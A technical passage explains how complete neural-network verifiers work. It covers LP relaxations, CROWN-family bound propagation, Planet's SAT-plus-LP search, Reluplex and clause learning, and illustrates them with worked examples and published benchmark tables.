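In the last two rows every phase is fixed and the LP is exact. Fixing every phase makes the LP exact for any ReLU network, because with no triangles left it contains only the network's equations and the limits of the region where they apply. Intervals can still be inexact at that point. With both neurons active they still give 4, although y equals 2·x1. A verifier that split only on phases and checked only intervals would therefore be incomplete.

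### Tightening the bounds with the query

The triangle's error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to −ul/(u − l). Narrower bounds on z shrink this gap. To get them, Ehlers adds the violation condition, here y ≥ 2.5, to the LP, then minimises and maximises the value of each neuron in turn. The new bounds hold only for counterexamples, which is enough because the verifier searches only for counterexamples.

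For the running example:

1. The triangles give y ≤ x1 + 2. With y ≥ 2.5, it follows that x1 ≥ 0.5.
2. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are now at least −0.5.
3. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the top of each triangle becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4.
4. Adding this up for both neurons gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4.

Since 2.4 is less than 2.5, the query is unsatisfiable, and the verifier has proved this without deciding any phases. The gap at z = 0 shrank from 1 to 0.4.

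Every round requires two linear programs per neuron, so one round can take 2,682 of them for the 1,341-node digit-recognition network that Ehlers tested. His verifier, Planet, runs these rounds before the search starts and ends them when the bounds change by less than 1.0 in total, or after 5,000 updates on very large networks.

Ehlers also tested these constraints in other programs, using the SMT solver Yices and the commercial optimiser Gurobi on 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Both were too slow for practical use on the plain encoding. Adding the triangles and tightened bounds made both much faster, and Gurobi then beat Planet on most queries. Much of the benefit therefore came from the relaxation rather than from Planet's search.

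### How errors build up over layers

The bounds on one layer depend on the relaxation of the layers before it. Suppose the example network feeds y into a third neuron with z3 = y − 2.5. The true y never exceeds 2, so z3 is at most −0.5 and the neuron is always inactive. But the first triangle LP gives only the bound y ≤ 3, which puts z3 between −2.5 and 0.5, so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable. The triangle relaxation of this neuron allows outputs of up to 0.5 where the real output is always 0, and this error carries over to the next layer.

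In a deep network, this happens at many neurons in many layers. A stable neuron that appears unstable also adds a Boolean variable, which can double the number of patterns to search. Tighter bounds early in the network therefore reduce both the error in later layers and the number of decisions in the search.

### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, a method from 2018, gets linear bounds without an LP solver. It works backwards from the output, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain. To find an upper limit on y, it takes these steps:

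1. Write y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with a straight line. If its weight is positive, use the top edge of the triangle. If its weight is negative, use a line below the ReLU, h ≥ α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the inputs are left.
4. Set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

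For the running example, this gives y ≤ x1 + 2 and a limit of 3, the same as the LP. CROWN also matches the LP in the other four rows of the table.

The choice of α affects the lower bound on y. With α = 1 for both neurons, y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. With α = 0, y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, starts from an initial α and improves it by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that tightens the bound.

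Neither version makes full use of the solver's decisions. Both replace a decided ReLU with its exact formula, but step 4 still searches the whole input box, including inputs that would put the neuron in the other phase. Suppose the solver has made h1 and h2 inactive, and a third neuron in the same layer has z = x1. Then x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so x1 can't be positive, but CROWN still gives x1 ≤ 1.

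β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, adds a multiple of each decided constraint to the bound:

x1 ≤ x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2, with β1 and β2 at least 0

This holds because z1 and z2 are zero or negative throughout the branch, so subtracting them cannot lower the right-hand side. With both multipliers at 0, the limit is 1, as in CROWN. With both at 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.5·x1, so the limit falls to 0.5. With both at 0.5, the terms cancel and the limit is 0. The verifier uses gradient ascent to search for good values of α and β together. Since any allowed values give a valid bound, it can stop after a few steps without risking a false proof.

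The multipliers can also be used to detect patterns that fit no input. In the impossible pattern from the first section, ReLU(x) is inactive and ReLU(x − 1) is active, so x ≤ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0. For any quantity q, adding β times each constraint gives q ≤ q − β·x + β·(x − 1) = q − β. As β grows, this upper bound on q falls without limit, so the branch must be empty. CROWN alone can't detect empty branches, so a complete verifier built on it also has to call an LP solver. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN combined with splitting is complete.

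With the best α and β, β-CROWN provably gives the same limit as the triangle LP if both use the same l and u for each neuron. β-CROWN can sometimes do better because it can adjust l and u during the optimisation, whereas the LP needs them fixed. Giving each hidden neuron its own set of α and β would take too many variables, so neurons in the same layer share a set.

These methods form the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. Its developers say in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it also adds linear constraints called cutting planes, and uses an exact integer-programming formulation for smaller networks.

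### Many cheap bounds or fewer tight ones

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound a large batch of branches at once. LP solvers are hard to run in parallel this way. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three CIFAR10 networks, with 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit per query. The three methods below use the same rule for choosing which neuron to split. "Tighter than triangle" refers to the linear relaxation used by Active Set, a GPU method.

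| Network | Bounds | Mean time | Mean branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle LP | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Base | tighter than triangle | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| Base | β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Wide | triangle LP | 2,871 s | 813 | 49% |
| Wide | tighter than triangle | 166 s | 2,233 | 3% |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 118 s | 217,691 | 3% |
| Deep | triangle LP | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
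| Deep | tighter than triangle | 190 s | 2,492 | 2% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 6 s | 205 | 0% |

On the Base network, the LP method handled about 0.4 branches per second and β-CROWN about 2,250. β-CROWN explored more branches, but its speed more than made up for this. The one-hour limit also cut off many LP runs, so their complete search trees would have been larger than the counts suggest. However, Wang and colleagues took the times for the other two methods from earlier papers, so hardware differences account for part of the gap.

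Another of their comparisons includes semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is usually tighter than linear ones but much slower. On 200 images and a convolutional MNIST network, CROWN without splitting took 0.1 seconds per image and proved 1% of them robust. The semidefinite method needed more than 20 hours per image and proved 43.4%. β-CROWN, which combined splitting with bounds that are quick to compute, proved 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds. No verifier could have proved more than 76.5%, because the network misclassified the other images or an attack had found counterexamples for them.

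### Updating hidden bounds during the search

In practice, verifiers that rely on fast bounds compute l and u for the hidden neurons once, at the start, and then optimise only the output bound in each branch, so the triangles don't shrink as the solver makes decisions. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per branch for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Its method keeps the linear formulas from the first pass and evaluates them again on a smaller set of inputs, which takes 0.3 seconds.

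Their worked example has x1 between −1 and 2, x2 between −2 and 1, and two hidden neurons with

z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6
z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7

The output is h1 − h2, and the property is that it is never negative. At the start, z1 ranges from −2 to 22 and z2 from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. Suppose the solver makes the first one inactive, which means x1 − 7·x2 + 6 ≤ 0. Since x2 ≤ 1, this gives x1 ≤ 1, and since x1 ≥ −1, it also gives x2 ≥ 5/7. On this smaller box, z2 is at most about −2.7, so the second neuron is inactive too. The output is therefore 0 throughout the branch, and the verifier can close it without another split.

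Shrinking the input box like this is called relaxed clipping. It is fast because one smaller box improves the bounds of every neuron at once, but the box still contains some inputs that break the constraint. Complete clipping works on one neuron at a time and uses the constraint itself. In this branch z2 ≤ z2 − β·z1 for any β ≥ 0, as in β-CROWN. The best β is either 0 or a value that cancels one of the inputs, so the program only has to sort a short list of these values. With β = 0, the limit on z2 is 5. With β = 1/7, x2 cancels and the limit is about 1.9. With β = 5, x1 cancels, leaving 34·x2 − 37, which gives a limit of −3, the exact maximum of z2 in the branch.

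With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time, and the result is approximate. On one query about an aircraft collision-avoidance network, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.5 seconds for Gurobi, and the bounds were off by 0.00085 on average.

Zhou and colleagues added both kinds of clipping to α,β-CROWN. They first tested it on benchmarks where the verifier splits the range of an input instead of a neuron's phase. The table shows the total time and number of branches for aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu), neural controllers (lsnc) and networks used inside computer systems (nn4sys).

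| Benchmark | Clipping | Branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| lsnc | relaxed | 92.4 million | 99 s |
| lsnc | relaxed and complete | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| acasxu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s |
| acasxu | relaxed | 3.1 million | 151 s |
| acasxu | relaxed and complete | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| nn4sys | relaxed | 2.7 million | 1,194 s |
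| nn4sys | relaxed and complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

The largest reduction in branches, 96% on lsnc, cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining branch took longer. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of branches but nearly doubled the running time. The benefit of clipping was clearer on a harder problem, a stability proof for a simulated quadrotor. The verifier failed to finish in three days without clipping, but took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping.

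Clipping also helped when the verifier split on phases. On a set of CIFAR100 queries, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 and reduced the average number of branches per proof from 1,536 to 153.

The best amount of clipping varies between networks. On one CIFAR10 network, Zhou and colleagues applied complete clipping to different numbers of neurons per layer, starting with those they expected to matter most:

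| Neurons clipped per layer | Queries proven | Mean branches | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s |
| all | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s |

The paper reports that clipping a moderate number of neurons saved up to 19% of the time, but in these figures the average time stayed about the same and the verifier completed two more proofs. Clipping every neuron cut the branches by more than two thirds but doubled the time and caused a timeout. In a similar test on lsnc, by contrast, the verifier got faster each time more neurons were clipped, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 seconds with all of them.

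## How the SAT solver and the linear program work together

Bounds and linear programs can rule out a partial pattern of phases, but a verifier must also pick the next pattern and keep track of those that have failed. Planet, a verifier that Ehlers published in 2017, uses a SAT solver for both tasks. The SAT solver is a modified version of MiniSat that calls GLPK, a free linear programming library, whenever it has to check arithmetic. Researchers call this design DPLL(T), where DPLL is the basic SAT search and T is the theory that a second solver handles, in this case linear arithmetic.

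### Planet's main loop

Planet gives each ReLU neuron two Boolean variables, p for "active" and q for "inactive". The clauses (p ∨ q) and (¬p ∨ ¬q) make exactly one of them true. Planet also supports max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. The phase of a max-pooling node is the input that supplies the maximum, so a node with 16 inputs gets 16 variables, exactly one of which must be true. At the start, the SAT formula contains only these constraints. The weights, the input limits and the property stay in the linear program.

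Planet first computes bounds for every node, using intervals and then rounds of linear programs. After that it runs a loop:

1. The SAT solver performs unit propagation. If the clauses conflict, it learns a clause and backtracks as usual.
2. Planet passes intervals through the network under the phases set so far and looks for further phases that they imply. If it finds any, it hands them to the SAT solver as clauses and goes back to step 1.
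3. Once steps 1 and 2 yield nothing new, the LP solver checks whether the triangle relaxation, with the phases set so far, still allows a violation.
4. If it doesn't, Planet adds a clause that forbids this combination of phases and goes back to step 1.
5. If it does, and some node still has no phase, the SAT solver makes a decision by setting another variable to true. Planet then goes back to step 1.

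The loop can end in two ways. When every node has a phase, the linear program is exact, so any solution step 3 finds contains a real counterexample and Planet returns "satisfiable". If no pattern of phases satisfies all the clauses, Planet returns "unsatisfiable".

Planet runs the fastest checks first and the linear programs last. The linear programs took up most of its running time in Ehlers's experiments. Each phase found in the first two steps also makes the next linear program tighter. After each decision, Planet runs an ordinary SAT search, because unit propagation alone can miss a contradiction. If no complete pattern satisfies the clauses, Planet reverses the decision.

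Step 2 works both forwards and backwards through the network. Ehlers gives an example with two ReLU neurons, r1 and r2, that feed a max-pooling node m. If r2's output is always at least 0.1 and the solver makes r1 inactive, then r1 outputs 0 and m has to take its value from r2. Step 2 can also work backwards from m. If m has to output at least 0.5, r1 is inactive and r2 is undecided, then r2 must be active, since otherwise m would output 0.

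### The loop on the two-neuron network

In the running example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the query is whether y can reach 2.5. To show the search, the run below skips step 2 and keeps the initial bounds of −2 and 2 for both neurons. Each neuron needs only one variable here, so a1 is true when h1 is active and a2 is true when h2 is active. A branch stays open if the maximum y in its linear program is at least 2.5.

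```
root                    LP maximum 3    open, decide h1
├── h1 inactive         LP maximum 2    closed
└── h1 active           LP maximum 3    open, decide h2
    ├── h2 inactive     LP maximum 2    closed
    └── h2 active       LP maximum 2    closed
```

At the root, the relaxation allows y = 3, so the solver has to make a decision, and it tries a1 = false. The maximum drops to 2, so Planet learns the clause (a1), and the SAT solver goes back to the root, where propagation makes a1 true.

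With h1 active, the linear program's maximum for y is again 3. It occurs at the input (1, 1), where h1 is exactly 2 and the triangle relaxation allows h2 to be 1, although the real neuron outputs 0. When the solver tries a2 = false, the maximum drops to 2, so Planet learns (¬a1 ∨ a2). Propagation then makes a2 true. With both neurons active, y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, so Planet learns (¬a1 ∨ ¬a2). The three learned clauses cannot all be true together, so the query is unsatisfiable.

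The tree has five nodes, three of which are leaves. Checking the four complete patterns one by one would have taken four linear programs instead of five, so the search saves no work on a network this small. It saves work when the patterns removed by closing a branch early outnumber the extra checks.

The second learned clause could also have been shorter. Whenever h2 is inactive, y equals h1 and can't exceed 2, so (a2) would have been enough. Planet finds shorter clauses with a procedure called elastic filtering.

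Backward reasoning like that in step 2 would settle this query without any decisions. Since y must be at least 2.5 and h1 is at most 2, h2 must be at least 0.5, so it is active. By the same argument, h1 is active too. A single linear program then gives a maximum of 2 for y, which is below the required 2.5, so the root is closed.

The loop can also end by finding the query satisfiable. If y only has to reach 1.5, the root is open, and it stays open when the solver makes h1 inactive. Making h2 inactive as well gives y = 0, which closes that branch, so propagation makes h2 active. Both phases are now set and the linear program still has a solution, such as the input (1, −1), where y = 2. Planet returns "satisfiable" only at this point, even though every input on the right edge of the square (x1 = 1) gives y = 2 and was a counterexample from the start.

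### Getting more out of an open branch

When a linear program has no solution, Planet derives a new clause from it. Usually there is a solution, and a plain feasibility check would then only show that the search can continue. To get more information from this case, Ehlers has the linear program minimise the sum of the outputs of all undecided ReLU neurons, with max-pooling nodes included at a tenth of the weight.

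For any given z, the lowest output the triangle allows is the neuron's true output. Lowering the outputs therefore tends to move them onto their true values. Ehlers writes the objective with minus signs, so the LP solver must maximise it to lower the outputs.

At the root of the example, the linear program minimises h1 + h2 while keeping the sum at 2.5 or more. One solution is the input (1, 0) with h1 = 1 and h2 = 1.5. Here h1 is correct, but h2 is 0.5 too high. Planet can use this result in two ways.

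**Caching.** The same solution puts h1 exactly on its active piece, so it also satisfies the linear program for "h1 active". Planet stores that partial pattern as feasible. When the SAT solver later makes h1 active, Planet skips the check and avoids solving one of the five linear programs in the tree. On a larger network, a solution that gives 80 of 100 undecided neurons their true values lets Planet skip every later check that only adds phases those 80 have in the solution.

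Planet can learn a clause without a branch failing first. If all undecided neurons were inactive, their outputs would add up to 0. The smallest sum the linear program allows is 2.5, so at least one of them must be active, which gives the clause (a1 ∨ a2). If the solver then sets h1 inactive, propagation immediately makes h2 active. Deeper in the tree, the clause also contains the negations of the phases already set. In a network with max-pooling nodes, Planet adds such a clause only if the linear program's solution gives each of those nodes the value of one of its inputs.

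The smallest sum doesn't always give the smallest error. Suppose one neuron has z1 = 0 and a later one has z3 = 1 − 2·h1. With the true value h1 = 0, the later neuron outputs 1, so the sum is 1. If the triangle allows h1 = 0.5, the later neuron can output 0 and the sum falls to 0.5. The linear program therefore returns the wrong value for h1.

The actual error of a neuron is the smaller of h and h − z. A linear program can't minimise a sum of such terms directly, because which of the two is smaller depends on the neuron's phase. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) use a cost that reaches zero only when every activation function holds exactly. They minimise it with a randomised local search, which steers the search towards a counterexample. This method can replace the ordinary check at each node of a complete search tree.

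### Planet's experiments

Ehlers first tested Planet on the network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It takes six numbers describing the vehicles' relative position and movement, and has 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer, 19 ReLU neurons and two ReLU outputs. For each of 100 examples, Ehlers looked for the largest ε, up to 0.05, at which the network's answer stays the same. He halved the range until he knew ε to within 0.002, which took five queries per example and 500 in total. As Bunel and colleagues point out, this method produces some queries very close to the point where the answer flips.

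When given Planet's triangles and refined bounds, Yices was still slower than Planet on these queries, but Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. The comparison with Yices is slightly uneven because Yices computes with exact fractions, while Planet and Gurobi round their numbers. Planet's only allowance for rounding is a margin of 0.0001 when it compares values, but Ehlers found no query on which Planet and Yices gave different answers.

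The second network classifies handwritten digits. It has 1,341 nodes and classifies 95.05% of the test images correctly. Most of its phase combinations come from 48 max-pooling nodes with 16 inputs each, and the rest come from 18 ReLU nodes. Ehlers gives the number of combinations as 16^48 · 2^8 · 2^10 = 2^162, but this product is 2^210.

| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An image whose score for "2" beats all others by 20 | found | 4 min 25 s |
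| The same, by 30 | found | 32 min 35 s |
| The same, by 35 | none within the limit | 4 h |
| The same, by 50 | impossible | 4 min 41 s |
| A given "3" read as a "4", each pixel changing by up to 8% | impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| The same, by up to 12% | none within the limit | 4 h |
| The same "3" read as a "4", with smooth noise | impossible | 9 min 2 s |

The first four rows show that a more demanding property isn't always harder to check. A margin of 50 is so far from achievable that the relaxation can rule it out fairly quickly, and images with a margin of 20 are relatively easy to find. A margin of 35 lies between the two, and Gurobi couldn't settle that query in four hours either, even with Planet's constraints.

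The noise queries cover less than full local robustness because they rule out only one of the nine wrong digits and keep the pixels near the border fixed. In the 12% case, Planet's output showed long learned clauses, each of which rules out relatively few patterns.

With the smooth noise in the last row, the changes to neighbouring pixels may differ by at most 5% of the brightness scale. A pixel in the middle of the image can then change by about half the scale, but isolated specks are impossible. Ehlers chose this limit to imitate stains on scanned paper. The limit adds only a few linear inequalities, which go directly into the linear program.

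Ehlers also had to simplify the digit network. On the original version, solving a single linear program for one node's lower bound took more than 30 minutes. Planet must solve two such programs per node before the search starts, so at that speed one round for 1,000 nodes would take about six weeks.

### Reluplex repairs neurons before it splits

Planet sets phases until the linear program is exact. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead assigns a value to every input, neuron and output, corrects these values one at a time, and splits on a neuron's phase only when the corrections keep failing.

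Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value and divides the variables into non-basic ones, which it can change directly, and basic ones, which it computes from the non-basic ones with linear equations. If a basic variable is outside its limits, simplex looks for a non-basic variable it can change to move the basic one back toward them. It swaps the roles of the two, a step called a pivot, and then moves the variable that was outside its limits back within them. This may push another variable outside its limits, so the procedure repeats. If no non-basic variable can help, the constraints have no solution.

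Reluplex stores each neuron's z and h as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). Once all variables are within their limits, it picks a neuron where h still differs from max(0, z) and changes either h or z to correct this. If the change breaks other constraints, Reluplex fixes those before moving on to the next neuron.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, where z1 = x, z2 = −x and y = h1 + h2. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0.

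| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| raise y to its lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| restore y = h1 + h2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| restore h1 = ReLU(z1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| restore z1 = x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| restore z2 = −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, every equation and both ReLUs hold, so x = 0.5 satisfies the query. Reluplex found this solution without deciding any phases, because it can stop as soon as its current values are consistent. Planet returns a counterexample only after every node has a phase.

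Repairs can also repeat endlessly. To prevent this, Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron and splits on the neuron's phase when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues found by experiment. This rule guarantees that the program eventually finishes, but the search can still take exponential time. They also prove that the verification problem is NP-complete.

Reluplex tightens the bounds on its variables during the search, which often fixes a neuron's phase without a split. In the tests, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix the phases of all the others. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, Reluplex can undo several splits at once, much as a CDCL solver jumps back over several decisions.

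Until Reluplex fixes a neuron's phase, however, its linear constraints only require h to be at least 0, at least z and at most u. Bunel and colleagues note that these constraints are looser than Planet's triangle. At the root of the running example, they let y reach 4, while the triangle limits it to 3.

### Reluplex on the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were a possible replacement for a lookup table of over 2 GB, and together took up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five outputs score the possible manoeuvres, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

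On eight simple satisfiable queries with a four-hour limit, the general-purpose solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. Gurobi took one second for each query that needed no splitting and ran out of time on the rest.

The main test covered ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for settled queries |
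|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower aircraft: "no turn" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proven, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| 2. Same situation: "no turn" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proven, 35 counterexamples | 23 h |
| 3. Aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "no turn" | 42 | all proven | 7.8 h |
| 4. Slower aircraft straight ahead, moving away: never "no turn" | 42 | all proven | 3.5 h |
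| 5, 6, 9, 10. Correct advice in four specific regions | 1 each | all proven | 89 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "no turn" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 h |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. The first property took about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 patterns that 300 neurons could form. The deepest chain of nested splits in each network averaged 47 splits.

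Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, was a real defect. The network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and the plan was to retrain it.

On one of these networks, Reluplex took much longer to prove local robustness over larger input sets. Around one test point, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1.

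These results date from 2017 and cover networks about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified. ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in the 2026 competition (Ladner et al.), but it is now much easier. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues state that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

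### How much the SAT solver contributed

Gurobi contains no SAT solver of the kind in Planet, yet it was usually slightly faster once it had Planet's constraints. The way Gurobi represents a ReLU helps to explain this. It solves mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

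h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·δ, h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

These constraints give h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. Gurobi first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, then splits into the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1 where necessary. The first upper limit on h rises with δ and the second falls, so h can be largest where they meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). As Bunel and colleagues show, this gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the top edge of Planet's triangle. Given good values of l and u, Gurobi therefore starts from the same relaxation as Planet and splits on the same phases.

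Without such values, the relaxation is much weaker. In their comparison, Katz and colleagues used one very large constant M in place of the bounds. With M = 1,000, the limit on y at the root of the running example rises from 3 to 1,001, unless Gurobi finds better bounds itself. A linear program this loose can rule out very little until most phases are set. This probably explains why Gurobi timed out on every query that needed splitting.

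The SAT solver may have helped Planet even though Gurobi was faster. Planet spent most of its time in GLPK, which is much less optimised than Gurobi, a commercial program. The SAT solver may therefore have reduced the number of linear programs, while GLPK took longer to solve each one. Ehlers compares running times, which combine the two effects.

Bunel and colleagues ran these tools again under equal conditions and added their own branch-and-bound program. It splits on phases as Planet does and uses the same triangles, but it learns no clauses. Instead, it recomputes all the bounds and rebuilds the relaxation in every branch. The average time per branch on 20 of the aircraft queries varied enormously:

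| Method | Time per branch |
|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 s |
| Gurobi with Planet's bounds | 0.017 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| Phase splitting with rebuilt relaxation | 1.69 s |

Planet's fast branches helped on the shallow collision network. Planet, Reluplex, and Gurobi with Planet's bounds were all extremely fast there, while the program that rebuilt its relaxation was much slower. On the deeper aircraft networks, the same program clearly beat Planet, although each of its branches took over 1,000 times as long. Errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer, so recomputing the bounds helps more in a deep network. On the aircraft networks, it helped more than Planet's learned clauses and fast branches combined.

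Planet did worse partly because it solved none of the satisfiable queries on the aircraft networks. The rebuilt-relaxation program also tests random inputs in each branch and explores the most promising branch first, so it can find a counterexample early, whereas Planet has to set every phase first. Reluplex, which can also stop early, was the best of the existing tools and settled 79% of the 188 aircraft queries within two hours each. The best new method, which splits input ranges instead of phases, settled 98% within one hour each.

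None of these tests compares Planet with a version that has clause learning switched off, so they don't measure how much the SAT solver contributes. The relaxation has clearly had more influence than the DPLL(T) design. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) still uses the name "Planet relaxation", whereas most current verifiers don't use DPLL(T), according to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025).

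Isac and colleagues argue for returning to that design, partly because a verifier with a separate SAT solver can benefit from every improvement in SAT solving. Their verifier, PICID, connects the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou, an existing neural network verifier, through a standard interface. Planet builds its clauses by solving further linear programs to find which phases caused a failure. PICID instead gets those phases from the proof that the branch is empty.

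## What the solver learns from a failed branch

When a branch fails, the solver can always learn the clause that negates all of the branch's decisions. In the running example, where a1 and a2 are true when h1 and h2 are active, the branch "h1 active, h2 inactive" gives (¬a1 ∨ a2). The failure didn't depend on the decision about h1, so the solver can instead learn (a2), which means that h2 must be active.

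Shorter clauses rule out more patterns. With 50 unstable neurons, a clause with three literals rules out 2^47 patterns, but one with 20 rules out only 2^30. The long clause saves no work in a search that goes through the tree in order, because all of its patterns lie inside the branch that has just failed, and the search would never return there. The short clause also rules out patterns in parts of the tree that the solver hasn't reached yet.

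### The work that a short clause saves

Suppose the network also has a third input x3 between −1 and 1, and a third hidden neuron h3 = ReLU(x3) that feeds some other output but not y. This neuron is unstable, so the solver may decide its phase, although the phase has no effect on y. Let a3 be true when h3 is active. If the solver decides h3 first and learns only negated decisions, the search looks like this, with the linear program's maximum for y at each node:

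```
root                          3   open
├── h3 inactive               3   open
│   ├── h1 inactive           2   closed, learn (a3 ∨ a1)
│   └── h1 active             3   open
│       ├── h2 inactive       2   closed, learn (a3 ∨ ¬a1 ∨ a2)
│       └── h2 active         2   closed, learn (a3 ∨ ¬a1 ∨ ¬a2)
└── h3 active                 3   open
    └── the same four checks again
```

All three clauses contain a3, so once h3 is active they are already true and can't force any phase. The solver searches the whole subtree again and needs 11 linear programs.

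With short clauses, the search goes differently:

1. The branch "h3 inactive, h1 inactive" fails because of h1 alone. The solver learns (a1) and returns to the root, where propagation makes h1 active.
2. The solver makes h3 inactive again, then h2. This branch fails because of h2 alone, so the solver learns (a2) and returns to the root.
3. With h1 and h2 both active, the maximum is again 2. No decision is left to undo, so the query is unsatisfiable.

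This takes seven linear programs, and the solver never has to try h3 active. If the solver decides n irrelevant neurons like h3 first, it solves 6·2^n − 1 linear programs with long clauses and 2n + 5 with short ones. For n = 10, that is 6,143 against 25. In practice the difference is much smaller, because few neurons are completely irrelevant and a good rule for choosing splits would leave those until last.

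### Elastic filtering

To get a short clause, the verifier has to find a small set of phases that already contradicts the query. Planet does this with elastic filtering, a method for finding contradictory constraints in linear programs that Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991. Each decided phase gets a slack variable, which measures how far the linear program may break that phase's constraints. The procedure then has three steps:

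1. The LP solver finds the smallest total slack for which a solution exists.
2. Planet picks a phase whose slack is above zero and fixes that slack at zero, so the phase has to hold exactly.
3. It repeats both steps until the linear program has no solution. The phases with a fixed slack then contradict the query, and the clause negates only those.

In the branch "h1 active, h2 inactive", y must be at least 2.5 and h1 is at most 2, so h2 must be at least 0.5. The solution with the least total slack therefore satisfies "h1 active" and violates "h2 inactive" by 0.5, for example at the input (1, 1). Planet then fixes the slack of h2 at zero. The next linear program has no solution, so Planet learns the clause (a2).

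The filtered clause is always valid, but it isn't always the shortest possible.

### Implied phases and restarts in NeuralSAT

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, which shortens clauses the way an ordinary SAT solver does. It uses an implication graph to record which phases forced which others, and traces each failure back through the graph to its causes.

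A solver can infer a neuron's phase from learned clauses or from bounds. After each decision, NeuralSAT tightens the input ranges with a linear program and computes linear bounds for every neuron. It then fixes the phase of every neuron that is stable under these bounds. Checking every neuron this way added about 4% to the running time on average.

Duong and colleagues' worked example has x1 between −1 and 1, x2 between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons with

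z1 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1
z2 = x1 + x2 − 1

The query is whether the output h2 − h1 − 1 can exceed 0. The initial bounds allow an output of up to 1. NeuralSAT makes h2 inactive, which lowers the upper bound to −1, so the branch fails and the solver learns that h2 must be active. This means x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 can't be negative. Then z1 is at least 0.5, so h1 must be active too. With both neurons active, the output is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The solver therefore finds the query unsatisfiable after only one decision.

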